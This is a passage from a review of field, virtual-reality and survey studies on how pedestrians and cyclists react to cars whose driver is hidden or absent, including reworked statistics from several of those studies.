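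Both encounters happened on the second day. The driver had driven conservatively on the first day, but on the second he approached faster and stopped later. After stopping fully, he briefly started forward again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. The team chose this lurch to imitate a car that detects pedestrians unreliably.

The two people who walked around the car had looked for a driver to clear up the confusion. Others stopped short or slowed down, and searched for a driver again when the car restarted. Sometimes people walked with exaggerated, deliberate movements, as if to show the car they were there. Pedestrians thus seem to have wanted cues from a driver most when the car's movements gave conflicting cues. This fits the video experiment by Onkhar and colleagues, in which a driver's gaze mattered most while the car was slowing down or waiting.

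In interviews afterwards, people spoke mostly favourably about the car. Of the 13 who described its driving style, 12 used words such as "safe", "smooth" or "conservative". Of the 22 who said whether the car had done what they expected, 19 said yes, 2 had no expectations and one compared it to an insecure driver. Most people also excused the car for creeping forward, and only one seemed upset. But some of the interviewees who liked the car also said that they had felt uncomfortable or had kept an eye on it while crossing, which would not have been clear from watching them cross.

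The researchers never ran the car with the driver visible, so the study could not show whether hiding the driver made a difference. Later papers have nonetheless cited it as finding no difference between a car with a driver and one without. Seven of the researchers watched the footage together and judged for themselves what was "normal". They reported paths and patterns of behaviour but did not measure how long people took to start crossing, so they might easily have missed it if the empty seat had made everyone hesitate for half a second.

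The reactions to the lurch are also hard to interpret without such a comparison. Pedestrians might walk around any car that stops and then starts again, and might look for the driver's face in an ordinary car too. To find out how much the empty seat contributed, the team would have had to repeat the second day with the same car, stickers and lurch, but without the driver's costume.

### How many people notice the empty seat

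In the earlier hidden-driver studies that Berge and colleagues reviewed, people noticed the missing driver in about 80–90% of encounters. The figure was far lower in their own experiment in Delft.

In one study, 37 cyclists rode a 530-metre route on a university campus four times and met a grey Toyota Yaris on each lap. The car approached at about 10 km/h and stopped about 1.5 metres from the cycle path. The driver wore a seat costume on two of the four laps, and nobody had told the cyclists that the car might look empty. Interviewers then asked them what they had looked at and whether anything had stood out. Eleven mentioned that the driver had been missing, and 19 talked about a driver or a person in the car without saying that there had sometimes been none. The other seven did not mention a driver, and one of them misremembered the car as white.

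Before a second set of four laps, the researchers told the cyclists that the car was sometimes driverless and asked them to call out "Yes, driver" or "No driver" as soon as they could tell. They were right in 93% of the 136 encounters with usable recordings, so many of them probably missed the empty seat on the first laps because they weren't looking for it.

Hensch and colleagues (2020), whose study Berge and colleagues describe, found it much harder to establish what people had seen. When the driver was hidden, 79% of participants correctly said that there was no driver. But when a driver was in plain view, only 52% recognised that someone was there, presumably because of glare on the windscreen. Some of the 79% may therefore have said there was no driver because they couldn't see into the car, rather than because they saw an empty seat.

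People missed or denied a driver more often when the seat looked empty than when someone was visible in it, but the size of the difference varied between studies. In the study by Hensch and colleagues, the rates were 79% and up to 48%, a ratio of about 1.6. Among the Delft cyclists who were looking for a driver, they were 94% and 7%, a ratio of about 13. A report of "no driver" was therefore good evidence in Delft that the cyclist had seen an empty seat, but weak evidence in the study by Hensch and colleagues. Rothenbücher and colleagues never showed people a visible driver, so this ratio can't be calculated for the 24 people at Stanford who said they had noticed that there seemed to be no driver.

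Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, drove a Nissan Leaf with a hidden driver around the University of Nottingham to test external displays. Apart from the displays, they added nothing to suggest that the car was driverless, and a researcher sat visibly in the back. Of 64 survey respondents, 33 (about half) said they believed that the car was driving on its own. The researchers report a figure of more than 80%, which also includes respondents who were not sure.

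| Study | Possible hints of automation | What researchers asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothenbücher and colleagues | Fake sensors and stickers | Open questions, then whether they could tell there was no driver | 24 of 30 had noticed |
| Large and colleagues | External displays on most runs | Whether the car was driving on its own | 33 of 64 yes, 20 not sure, 11 no |
| Berge and colleagues, first laps | No announcement | What they looked at and whether anything stood out | 11 of 37 mentioned the missing driver |
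| Berge and colleagues, later laps | Researchers said the car was sometimes driverless | To call out whether there was a driver | 94% correct when the seat looked empty |

The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between 80% at Stanford and 30% in Delft to a single cause. Cyclists have to watch the path ahead, and the Delft interviewers did not ask directly about a missing driver. But the props at Stanford probably helped a great deal. Moore, Currano and colleagues (2019) thought few people would have noticed without them, in a passage of *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* that Berge and colleagues quote. According to Sirkin and colleagues, the props made people stare at the car, which is how so many saw that nobody was in it.

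The rate of noticing matters for every other result. If people who overlook the empty seat behave as usual, then:

average change in behaviour = share who notice × change among those who notice

A small average effect may mean that the empty driver's seat hardly matters to anyone, or that it matters only to the few people who notice it. If noticing it makes people look at the car for two seconds longer, the average looking time rises by 1.6 seconds when 80% of people notice, but by only 0.6 seconds when 30% do. Comparing people who noticed with those who didn't wouldn't settle the question, because people who look longer for some other reason are also more likely to notice.

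Props make the disguise more effective but also make it harder to tell what people are reacting to. A pedestrian who stares at the Stanford car may be looking at the lidar rather than the apparently empty seat. This is less of a problem for predicting reactions to today's robotaxis, since many of them have visible sensors and a company name as well as an empty seat.

### Longer looks in the Netherlands

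In *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, Li, Currano and colleagues (2020) included a normal car for comparison, which the Stanford study did not. In a Dutch field study with 130 participants, they found that pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met a car with a hidden driver. Groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than people walking alone did, but looked at the normal car for less time.

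This reversal suggests that people looked at the two cars for different reasons. People walking alone may have looked longer at the normal car because they had to check for themselves whether it would stop, whereas in a group one person can check for everybody. That does not explain why groups looked longer at the car that seemed to have no driver. It is more likely that one person noticed something odd and pointed it out to the others. If so, much of the extra looking was curiosity, and it is weak evidence about whether pedestrians missed having a driver's signals.

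Some of the Delft cyclists described the same reaction. One said they tended to stare longer when there was no driver because it was "a little bit strange". Another noticed the empty seat only while passing the car and turned round to look at it again, when looking could no longer help them decide whether to go first.

Looking for a driver does take attention, however. In the last ten seconds of each encounter, the Delft cyclists looked at the car 27% of the time when they had no instructions and 45% of the time, or almost two seconds longer, when they had to say whether someone was driving. They also slowed down slightly more, to 84% of their top speed instead of 86%. In the second session they also had to read letters from a sign on the way, which may explain some of the slowing but is unlikely to explain the longer looks at the car. Pedestrians who felt they had to work out who was driving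 each approaching car would presumably have less attention left for the rest of the traffic.

Li and colleagues also showed videos of hidden-driver cars to 101 people online and compared the results with earlier data from the United States and Mexico. Fewer people believed the car was driving itself when they saw it in a video than when they met it on the street. Of the possible influences on this belief that the researchers examined, including characteristics of the car and participants' feelings, only noticing that no driver was visible predicted it significantly.

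If people need to see an empty seat before they believe that a car is driving itself, many will mistake an automated car with a safety operator for an ordinary one, even if it has sensors on the roof. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and at Stanford at least two people were convinced that the car was driving itself without being sure that the seat was empty. Large lettering on the doors may convince some pedestrians instead.

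### Cars that simply stop

Moore and colleagues drove their apparently driverless car, which had no lights or displays to replace a driver's signals, in everyday traffic. Some pedestrians were surprised, others did not notice that the car looked automated, and all crossed in front of it. *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), a short account that accompanies a video of the encounters, adds that people crossed with little hesitation and that most paid little attention to the car's unusual appearance. The researchers concluded that in routine encounters a car's motion may be enough without added signals.

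The fieldwork also formed part of Moore's (2019) doctoral thesis, *The design of implicit pedestrian-autonomous vehicle interactions*. Moore reports that most of the pedestrians who spoke to researchers described the experience as positive. He says the car's engine sound, as well as its motion, showed people that it was safe to cross. Electric cars make little noise at low speed, so an artificial engine note that falls as the car slows could give pedestrians a further cue. He also says his work does not cover all crossing situations.

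These results are good evidence that pedestrians will cross without a driver to wave them on, but much weaker evidence that the empty seat makes no difference. If the empty seat made 20 out of 100 pedestrians wait one second longer before crossing in front of a stopped car, all 100 would still cross, so the crossing rate would not change. The average delay would rise by 0.2 seconds, which researchers could detect only by timing people in front of cars with and without a visible driver.

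The best-known hidden-driver vehicle was a "driverless" van in Arlington, Virginia, which caused a stir on the internet in 2017 until it emerged that a man disguised as a car seat was driving it. Axios' *Undercover 'driverless' car tests light signals for pedestrians* (2017) reports that Ford was testing light signals, aiming to create a standard visual language for automated vehicles. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the trial and made the driver's costume. According to Ford (2017), the researchers chose lights because people already understand indicators and brake lights, and rejected symbols because few people recognise them. A light bar on the windscreen showed when the van was supposedly driving itself, when it was beginning to yield and when it was about to set off.

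The trial produced far more driving than the university studies, but Ford's early reports contained little about pedestrians' behaviour. Autocar Pro's *Ford and Virginia Tech conduct tests to help autonomous cars communicate better* reports more than 150 hours of driving, about 1,800 miles and over 1,650 activations of the lights, at places such as junctions, car parks and airport roads. The researchers still had to analyse how people had responded.

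Ford also released a video. According to IBTimes UK, pedestrians in it looked bewildered and several stopped to take pictures, but none panicked or tried to trick the van into stopping. The video cannot show how common these reactions were, because a company is likely to choose the most striking ones. The van also had an unfamiliar light bar as well as a seemingly empty seat, and either or both could have caused the bewilderment.

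### Mexico City and Colima

The clearest difference in crossing behaviour is between Mexico City and Colima, a smaller city. In *¡Vamos!*, Currano, Park and colleagues (2018) observed how 113 pedestrians in Mexico City and 81 in Colima responded to a car with a hidden driver. They recorded whether people crossed, which path they took, whether they changed pace and how they watched the car. People in Mexico City more often kept their pace and crossed in front of the car, while those in Colima more often stopped in front of it.

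The difference shows that a result from one city may not hold in another, even within the same country. Pedestrians in Colima may stop more often for any car, because traffic or driver behaviour is different there, so they were not necessarily warier of the empty seat. To measure the empty seat's effect, researchers would need to observe pedestrians in both cities with a visible driver and with a hidden one. The effect in each city would be the rate of stopping with the hidden driver minus the rate with the visible driver. If people in Colima stopped 40% of the time for the empty-looking car and 35% of the time for an ordinary one, for example, the seat would account for only 5 percentage points.

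Berge and colleagues report that the Mexican study also found some playfulness, and Large and colleagues specifically mention pedestrians who played with the car to test its sensors. The game of chicken predicts similar behaviour. But a brief street study can't distinguish someone who steps in front of a car once to see what happens from a commuter who counts on cars stopping every morning.

### Ordinary crossing and unusual looking

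| Study | Place | What the main result covers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothenbücher and colleagues | Stanford campus | Empty-looking car, driven smoothly or jerkily | Nearly all took normal paths; 2 of 49 at the car park exit walked around the car |
| Currano and colleagues | Mexico City and Colima | Empty-looking car in two cities | Kept their pace more in Mexico City, stopped more in Colima |
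| Moore and colleagues | Everyday traffic | Empty-looking car without displays | All crossed in front |
| Li and colleagues | Netherlands | Empty-looking car and normal car | Changed their behaviour; groups looked longer than single walkers only at the empty-looking car |
| Berge and colleagues | Delft campus | Cyclists with and without the task of spotting a driver | Looked longer and slowed slightly more when searching |

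Much of the apparent conflict disappears when crossing and looking are treated as separate measures. People can stare at a car, feel uneasy about it and still walk in front of it, as some of the Stanford interviewees did. Whether someone crosses is also a crude measure when the car always stops and the pedestrian has priority. Looking time can vary by fractions of a second, so measuring it can reveal reactions that don't change the crossing rate.

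How the car drove probably explains more of the crossing results than whether a driver was visible. In Moore's study, the car stopped for pedestrians and they crossed. At Stanford, nobody walked around the car until it began to lurch. In Delft, the car's speed and stopping place were meant to make cyclists somewhat unsure who would go first, but several said the car was moving too slowly to hit them. The missing driver confused one cyclist, who still did not expect a collision. After the second session, many cyclists said they felt safer with a driver than without one, although most had felt safe throughout. Not seeing a driver can therefore change how people feel about an encounter even when the car's motion determines what they do.

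None of these studies shows whether pedestrians will keep taking these longer looks. When the studies took place, an empty driver's seat was a novelty almost everywhere, and people photographed the Stanford car and posted about it on social media. In Austin or San Francisco today, a pedestrian may pass several driverless cars on the way to work. If people stared out of curiosity, they should look less as such cars become familiar. If they were searching for a driver's signals, they should keep searching whenever a car behaves ambiguously, at least until they learn to get the same information elsewhere.

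## Controlled experiments that vary the person in the driver's seat

Few of the street studies compared the empty-looking car with an ordinary one, and the researchers could not control when a pedestrian looked up. In a controlled experiment, researchers can show the same people the same car many times and change only who sits in the driver's seat and what that person is doing. These experiments are less realistic, because it would be dangerous to send volunteers out in front of a moving car. Instead, participants say whether they would cross, or they take a step on the pavement or walk through an empty room wearing a virtual-reality headset.

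### A newspaper behind the wheel

Malmsten Lundgren, Habibovic and colleagues staged some of the first such encounters at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles* (Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. The team hid the steering wheel of a right-hand-drive Volvo and fitted a dummy wheel on the left, where Swedish drivers normally sit. A person posing as the driver sat behind the dummy wheel and tried to make eye contact with the pedestrian, talked on the phone or read a newspaper, while a colleague drove from the right-hand seat.

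Thirteen people each encountered the car eight times on a dead-end street. In four encounters, they watched it approach at 7 km/h without slowing and turned away from it when they would no longer have felt comfortable crossing. In the other four, they stood facing a researcher until the car had stopped about 2 metres from an imaginary zebra crossing, then turned round and said whether they would cross.

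The team published the results in 2017. As Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues (2018) summarise them in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, every participant was willing to cross after eye contact, but most were unwilling when the driver was inattentive or the driver's seat was empty.

This is a large effect for such a small group, and the design probably enlarged it. Participants who turned round to find a stopped car had not seen it brake, so the person at the wheel was almost their only clue to whether it would stay stopped. The attentive driver also sought eye contact, which is more than most drivers do. The team did not test a driver who simply watched the road, so the phone and the newspaper may have alarmed people, or people may just have lacked the reassurance of eye contact.

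The empty seat is even harder to interpret because the real driver stayed visible on the right. Participants saw a car with nobody at the apparent wheel and an adult in the seat beside it, much like the Teslas in Austin that carried a human monitor in the front passenger seat. These two encounters also always came last, after participants had met the car at least six times. Habibovic and colleagues concluded that an automated vehicle has to convey its intentions through an external display or its own movement. The experiments in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* tested such a display.

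Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues measured pedestrians' crossing decisions by having them take a step rather than answer a question. On a closed road at the edge of the Delft campus, a white Toyota Prius approached each of 24 students 20 times. The man behind the wheel watched the road, held up a newspaper, or sat with his hands off the wheel and avoided eye contact while the car carried "self-driving" signs. In most runs he only pretended to drive, while the passenger next to him controlled the car with a joystick. Participants walked up to the kerb and took a step back at the last moment they would still have crossed. The time the car then needed to reach them was their critical gap, the shortest gap they would accept.

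In the joystick runs with an attentive man at the wheel, participants stepped back when the car was on average 7.4 seconds away. With a newspaper reader at the wheel, they stepped back at 7.6 seconds when the car came from the left and 7.0 seconds when it came from the right. Neither these gaps nor participants' self-rated stress, which was low throughout, differed significantly between the two conditions.

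The experiment also tested motion cues by accident, because the car was slower under joystick control. When the man at the wheel really was driving, the car looked the same as in the attentive joystick runs but was travelling at about 16 km/h instead of 11.5 km/h when participants stepped back. They accepted gaps almost two seconds shorter, a far larger change than the newspaper produced. They stepped back at nearly the same distance, roughly 23 to 26 metres, so they seem to have judged by distance and made too little allowance for speed.

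The study is too small to show that the newspaper had no effect. Gaps within each condition had a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. If participants' gaps with and without the newspaper correlate at 0.5, the average difference can be estimated from 24 people only to within about 0.6 seconds, so a half-second hesitation could have gone undetected.

Participants' accounts afterwards look quite different. Twenty of the 24 had noticed that the man was doing something other than driving, and 19 of those said it had influenced their decision. Six said they had stepped back earlier, and five said they had been more hesitant or careful. One said he had let the car come closer because he assumed it was driving itself and would always yield.

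But the researchers had also asked an open question straight after each run about what participants had taken into account. Speed and distance made up 60% of the factors people named. Even in the newspaper runs, the newspaper accounted for only 33 of the 141 factors named. The direct question at the end of the hour may have drawn out people's views on how they should react to a driver who is reading. Some may also have recognised the newspaper only after stepping back. A raised newspaper is easier to spot than a face, but most participants in the windscreen experiment by AlAdawy and colleagues could not see at 25 metres whether a car had a driver at all.

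Participants also disagreed about whether a human was driving. Of the 20 whose answers were audible over the wind on the recordings, 9 thought a human had driven every time, 8 thought the car had sometimes driven itself, 1 thought it always had, and 2 were unsure. Some participants therefore saw the person reading a newspaper as a reckless driver, while others saw an idle passenger. The averages combine both interpretations.

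### Attentive, distracted or absent in virtual reality

*Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle* (Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared an attentive driver, a distracted driver and an empty car. Twenty participants aged 18 to 33 wore a headset, stood at the kerb of a virtual one-way road and physically walked when they crossed. A white car passed at 30 km/h, and a blue one followed 3.5 or 5.5 seconds behind. The blue car was either empty or had a man in the driver's seat who looked ahead or down at his phone. It kept its speed in half the trials, and in the other half it began to brake 32.5 metres away and stopped 2.5 metres short of the participant's path.

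Three driver conditions, two gaps and two kinds of driving made 12 combinations. Participants were meant to see each combination nine times, for 108 trials per participant, but equipment failure cut two people's sessions to 72 trials each. The total was 2,088 trials.

Everyone crossed whenever the car yielded, so only the trials in which it kept going can show whether the driver influenced the decision to cross. The team reports the results as odds ratios, where odds are the number of crossings for each refusal. Participants crossed 70% of the time in front of an attentive driver who did not yield, so the odds were 70 to 30, or 2.33. The odds ratio for the empty car was 1.24, which would raise the odds to 2.89 and the crossing rate to 74%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 1.84, which corresponds to crossing rates from about 66% to 81%. The data are therefore compatible with people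 crossing slightly less often in front of the empty car or noticeably more often.

The odds ratio for crossing in the short gap, compared with the long one, was 0.08. For example, the ratio would be 0.08 if 92% of people crossed in the long gap and 48% in the short one.

| | Gap of 3.5 s instead of 5.5 s | Empty seat instead of attentive driver | Distracted instead of attentive driver |
|---|---|---|---|
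| Odds of crossing, car keeps going | × 0.08 | × 1.24 | × 1.54 |
| Start of crossing, car keeps going | 0.09 s earlier | 0.03 s earlier | 0.03 s earlier |
| Start of crossing, car yields | 3.08 s later | 0.04 s earlier (all trials) | 0.07 s later |
| Safety margin, car keeps going | 1.40 s smaller | 0.01 s smaller | 0.10 s smaller |
| Felt safety, 1 to 7 | Not asked | 1.7 points lower | 2.7 points lower |

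Two seconds is a large change in the gap, so a fairer comparison converts the effect of an empty seat into seconds of gap. If the log odds of crossing rise linearly with the gap, each extra second adds about 1.26. The confidence interval for the empty seat is then equivalent to a change in the gap of between 0.15 seconds shorter and 0.5 seconds longer. In this experiment, replacing an attentive driver with an empty seat affected the crossing decision no more than an extra half second of gap would, and it may have had no effect.

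The three-second delay in the table shows how people used the car's motion to decide when to cross. In the short-gap trials, the yielding car started to brake just before the road became clear, but it needed to slow by only about 1.2 m/s² to stop from 30 km/h over 30 metres. (The paper gives the deceleration as 8.3 metres per second, which is the car's speed.) Participants could hardly have seen such gentle braking at first, and most waited until the car had almost stopped. In the long-gap trials, the car didn't start to brake until 1.6 seconds after the road had cleared, and many people were willing to cross without waiting for it.

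Participants could see the driver unusually well because the team had removed the car's windows to avoid reflections. When later asked to press a button as soon as they saw someone inside, participants did so at 34 metres on average, about 4 seconds before the car would arrive, though individual presses ranged from 10 to 75 metres. When the road cleared, the second car was about 29 metres away in the short-gap trials and 46 metres away in the others. Any effect of a visible driver should therefore have been stronger with the short gap, but the researchers found no sign of this. A real windscreen hides much more, so the experiment should, if anything, overstate how much occupancy affects crossing.

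But the design could also understate the driver's effect on pedestrians. The car yielded in exactly half the trials whoever was in it, so over 108 trials participants could learn that the driver gave no clue to whether it would stop. On a street, a driver looking at his phone is less likely to stop than one watching the road. People who ignored the distracted driver by the end of the hour might still wait for him outside the experiment.

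### Reworking the Leeds figures

The empty seat had one statistically significant effect on behaviour. Across all trials, participants left a safety margin 0.08 seconds smaller in front of the empty car than in front of the car with an attentive driver. At 30 km/h, a car covers about 67 centimetres in that time. In the trials in which the car kept going, the estimated difference was only 0.01 seconds, with a standard error of 0.08. Those trials are the ones that matter for safety, because a slightly smaller margin in front of a stopping car poses little risk.

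Even the 0.08 seconds may partly reflect how the team built its statistical models. These included each participant's ratings of how risky and how manageable it was to cross in front of each kind of driver, but those ratings are reactions to the driver. The estimates for the empty seat therefore apply to people who feel as safe and capable as they would with an attentive driver, and they leave out any effect the empty seat has by making people feel less safe or capable.

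The published figures are detailed enough to put that part back, at least roughly. One extra point on the two rating scales multiplied the odds of crossing by 1.19 (perceived behavioural control) and 1.06 (felt safety). The exponents below are the differences in average rating from the attentive driver:

```
Empty seat:         1.24 × 1.19^(−0.58) × 1.06^(−1.71) ≈ 1.01
Distracted driver:  1.54 × 1.19^(−1.06) × 1.06^(−2.67) ≈ 1.10
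```

A ratio of 1 means no difference. *Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the team's earlier conference paper on the same experiment, gives simple crossing rates that agree with this. When the car kept going, people crossed 70% of the time with an attentive driver, 71% with a distracted one and 70% with none. The same correction shrinks the loss of safety margin from 0.08 seconds to about 0.02. The evidence that the driver hardly affected behaviour is thus stronger than the later paper's models suggest.

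The paper contradicts itself about the distracted driver. Its abstract reports that people started crossing sooner in front of him, but its discussion, like the 2019 abstract, reports that they started later. Each account describes part of the result, but neither establishes how people react to distracted drivers. Participants started 0.07 seconds later than with the attentive driver when the car yielded, and about 0.03 seconds sooner when it kept going. The simple averages over all trials were 0.87 and 0.88 seconds.

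A more important contradiction concerns whether participants who believed the vehicles were automated crossed more or less often. At the end, 12 participants said they had felt they were interacting with automated vehicles, and 8 said they had not. According to the text, the 12 crossed more often, but the results table gives them an odds ratio of 0.58, which means they crossed less often. The table is probably right, because its figures for the believers have the same pattern of signs as those for the short gap, which everyone agrees made people cross less. The table also fits the other measures. When the car kept going, believers started 0.24 seconds later, took 0.40 seconds longer to walk across and had a margin 0.58 seconds smaller.

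If so, people who thought the cars were automated hesitated more often and left a smaller margin when they did cross. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not assign the belief and the 12 may just have been slower walkers. The paper also reports a standard error of 0.03 seconds for the difference in margin over all trials. With groups of only 12 and 8 people, an error that small would require individuals' average margins to vary by less than a tenth of a second within each group, and pedestrians vary more than that. The model seems to have treated hundreds of crossings by the same few people as independent.

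The ratings have a similar problem. After the last trial, participants looked at a picture of each driver condition and rated how safe it would be to cross. The averages were 5.69 for the attentive driver, 3.98 for the empty car and 3.02 for the distracted driver, where 7 is safest. Twenty people rating three pictures give 60 ratings, but the degrees of freedom in the significance test imply 522. That is exactly the number obtained by counting each rating nine times, once for each repetition of a scenario, or six times for the two people with shorter sessions:

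```
18 people × 3 ratings × 9  +  2 people × 3 ratings × 6  =  522
```

Copying each rating nine times adds no information, but it makes chance differences look significant. A rough recalculation from the published averages and standard deviations, using 20 ratings for each picture, reduces the test statistic for felt safety from 145 to about 17, which is still far beyond what chance would produce. For perceived behavioural control, where the averages were 5.61, 5.03 and 4.55 in the same order, the statistic is only about 3, a borderline result. The recalculation is probably a little too strict because it ignores that the same people rated all three pictures.

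People therefore did feel safer with an attentive driver, by a wide margin, and crossed the road in the same way regardless.

### Why a man on his phone rated lower than nobody

Participants rated the car with the distracted driver almost a full point less safe than the empty car. If they had seen him only as a back-up, they should have rated his car at least as safe as the empty one. The simplest explanation is that they thought he was driving.

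Participants rated the driver with a phone lower than the attentive driver, even though both drivers' cars yielded equally often. Each participant had met the phone user's car up to 36 times in the headset. The lower ratings must therefore come from what participants already knew about drivers with phones, or from a sense that they ought to disapprove of them. Participants still crossed in front of him as readily as in front of anyone else.

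This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. With 20 people, the difference between the distracted driver and the empty car is uncertain by about a point either way, and Nuñez Velasco and colleagues did not find it significant. They also asked whether participants had felt they were dealing with automated vehicles as a group, not about each vehicle separately. A participant could reasonably have decided that only the empty cars drove themselves. Separate ratings from the 12 participants who felt the vehicles were automated and the other 8 would have helped, but the paper does not give them. A firmer test would be to tell everyone that software drives all the cars and see whether the man with the phone still gets the lowest rating.

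### Trust when every car is empty

Other virtual-reality experiments keep occupancy constant and vary how automated cars drive. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people, nearly all of them students, to carry numbered balls across a two-lane street while walking on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. All the cars were empty, approached at 35 mph, and drove defensively, normally or aggressively. Defensive cars reacted from 50 metres away and slowed to about 9 mph if someone was waiting at the kerb. Normal cars reacted from 30 metres and slowed to about 16 mph. Aggressive cars reacted only within 10 metres and did not slow for people at the kerb. Half the conditions had traffic lights.

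Participants rated their trust in the cars after each condition. The more aggressive they found the driving, the less they trusted the cars. Traffic lights raised trust and weakened the effect of aggressive driving. Trust averaged 5.7 out of 7 across all conditions, so pedestrians can trust a car with an empty driver's seat, though how much they do depends on how the car drives and whether there is a traffic light. Jayaraman and colleagues doubt whether their findings carry over to automated vehicles with safety drivers, and they could not test this because their study did not include an occupied car.

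The researchers also tested whether trust was related to behaviour. Higher trust went with stepping out closer to an approaching car and spending more time jaywalking, which looks like early overtrust. It also went with longer waits at the kerb, which the researchers had not expected. Traffic lights may explain the longer waits. The researchers predicted behaviour from the average trust in each condition, and trust was highest where there were traffic lights, which also make people wait. The other links could have similar causes.

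Looking time is just as hard to interpret as a measure of trust. When the cars drove normally or aggressively, people who trusted them more looked at them less while crossing, which makes sense if looking is a way of checking. Yet participants spent 25% of their time looking at approaching cars that drove defensively and only 13% looking at those that drove aggressively. If looking time measured distrust, this would mean that people distrusted the defensive cars more than the aggressive ones. Participants may instead have looked at the defensive cars more because these were slower and stayed in view for longer.

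Experiments that compare automated with human-driven cars address occupancy more directly, but they usually change several things at once. Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker (2020), in *Pedestrians’ road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles*, had 60 people steer a pedestrian across a road on a computer screen to catch a train. The automated vehicles, described as "driverless" in the questionnaire, appeared alongside conventional ones. Whether people crossed depended on the car's distance, whether there was a zebra crossing and, unlike in the Leeds experiment, whether the car was automated. Participants' trust in automated vehicles and their willingness to break traffic rules also helped to explain their decisions. The effect of automation might come from the missing driver or from what people believe about driverless vehicles, and steering a figure on a screen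 also feels less risky than walking into a road, even a virtual one.

The same problem affects a larger, more recent set of virtual crossings. In *An empirical investigation of Pedestrians’ crossing behaviors and trust* (KC, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), 56 adults each completed six scenarios on fast main roads with a central refuge, making 336 crossings in all. In front of automated vehicles, people waited less at the kerb and on the refuge, crossed faster and had fewer collisions. Despite setting off sooner, they had larger safety margins, measured as post-encroachment time.

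The believers in Leeds did the opposite, starting to cross later and with smaller margins. The two results need not conflict, because the automated cars' braking could explain both the larger margins and the lower number of collisions. To attribute the difference to an empty seat, researchers would have to give both kinds of car the same speed and braking and change only who is visible.

In the survey by KC and colleagues, participants expressed more confidence in human-driven vehicles but rated automated ones as more predictable, dependable, responsible and reliable. People expressed similarly mixed feelings after encountering the Stanford car.

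### Rule-breaking and who is watching

On the social account, a person in the car restrains pedestrians because people don't like to annoy a driver. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, studied how other people on the pavement, rather than in the car, affect jaywalking. Thirty-six participants played a virtual-reality game in which they delivered pizzas across a busy street. They could dash through a gap of about 3 seconds between two waves of traffic or wait for the second wave to pass. Sometimes they earned a bonus point only if they dashed. The first car of the second wave was either automated or human-driven.

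The researchers told participants that automated cars would always yield and that human drivers might not. Participants could gesture to a human driver, which worked half the time. They were either alone on the pavement or beside a mother and child waiting for the traffic to clear, a pedestrian who walked out and stopped the cars, or a police officer who might catch them and void the delivery.

When participants did not know whether the human driver would stop, the estimated probability of crossing was 73% in front of an automated car and 26% in front of a human-driven one. Millard-Ball predicted this exploitation, and the conditions favoured it, because people knew that the automated car was harmless and had a reason to hurry. Şahin and colleagues then looked at trials in which both kinds of car posed a comparable risk, because the human driver had responded to the gesture or could have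 done. The difference disappeared, with 71% crossing in front of automated cars and 72% in front of human-driven ones.

This suggests that people exploited the certainty that the car would stop, whether a human or software provided it. The second comparison is less reliable than the first because it used only 524 of the 860 trials and selected them partly by what participants had done. It left out trials in which participants ran in front of a human-driven car without knowing whether it would stop. Those were presumably the boldest decisions, and excluding them from only the human-driven side could hide a difference or create one.

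The police officer cut the estimated probability of crossing from 38% when participants were alone to 16%. The mother and child made no difference overall. In the trials with comparable risk, however, their presence lowered crossing by 19 percentage points in front of human-driven cars and not at all in front of automated ones. This difference might mean people feel less bound by good manners when no driver is involved, but it was the only significant interaction among several the team tested and may be due to chance.

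An officer who can take away points is also a poor substitute for an irritated passenger, who can show annoyance but can't impose a penalty. To test whether someone inside the car restrains pedestrians, researchers could run the same game using only automated cars that are certain to stop, with a passenger in half of them. If people jaywalked less in front of the occupied cars, fear of a collision could not be the reason.

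## Surveys and experiments that change only what people are told

An empty driver's seat also suggests that software is driving, so comparing an occupied car with an empty one can't show whether that belief or the missing driver makes a pedestrian uneasy. To isolate the effect of the belief, researchers can keep the car the same and change only what they tell people about who or what is driving it (declared control).

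### Why a label is not an empty seat

In the virtual-reality experiment in Leeds, participants rated the safety of crossing in front of an attentive driver at 5.7 out of 7, and in front of an empty car at 4.0. Suppose they had also seen the attentive man with a caption saying that software was driving. The middle rating below is invented.

| In the driver's seat | What people are told | Felt safety |
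|---|---|---|
| Attentive person | A human is driving | 5.7 |
| Attentive person | Software is driving | 5.2 |
| Nobody | Software is driving | 4.0 |

Of the total drop of 1.7 points, 0.5 then comes from learning that software is driving and 1.2 from removing the person. The 1.2 points are the difference a safety operator makes to a pedestrian who already knows that the car is automated. An experiment that changes only the label measures only the 0.5-point effect.

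Explanations of why drivers matter differ on how much of the effect should come from the label. If a person in the seat only makes the car look ordinary, labelling the car as automated should cause nearly all the loss of trust. If pedestrians want a driver's glances and nods, the label should have little effect, because they can still see the person's face. The table has no row for a human-driven car with nobody inside, which exists only when the driver is remote.

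### Eight clips from Vancouver

Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy bias*, tested the effect of the label "self-driving vehicle" alone. They filmed ordinary traffic at crosswalks without signals in Vancouver and picked eight clips, each 7 to 17 seconds, in which a pedestrian and a dark, late-model saloon car came close to each other. They chose such cars because viewers could believe they were automated. Each participant saw four of the clips, chosen at random, labelled "self-driving vehicle" and the other four labelled "regular vehicle". Different participants therefore saw the same clip under different labels, with the car's speed, braking and appearance unchanged.

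The team recruited participants in British Columbia in late 2021 through advertisements that did not mention automated vehicles. After each clip, people rated whether the car had yielded and should have yielded, whether the pedestrian had felt comfortable, and whether the risk of injury had been low. At the end, the team revealed the deception and asked again for consent. Of the 1,557 people who started, 1,133 remained after the team removed those who dropped out, refused consent, lived outside the province or clicked through too fast.

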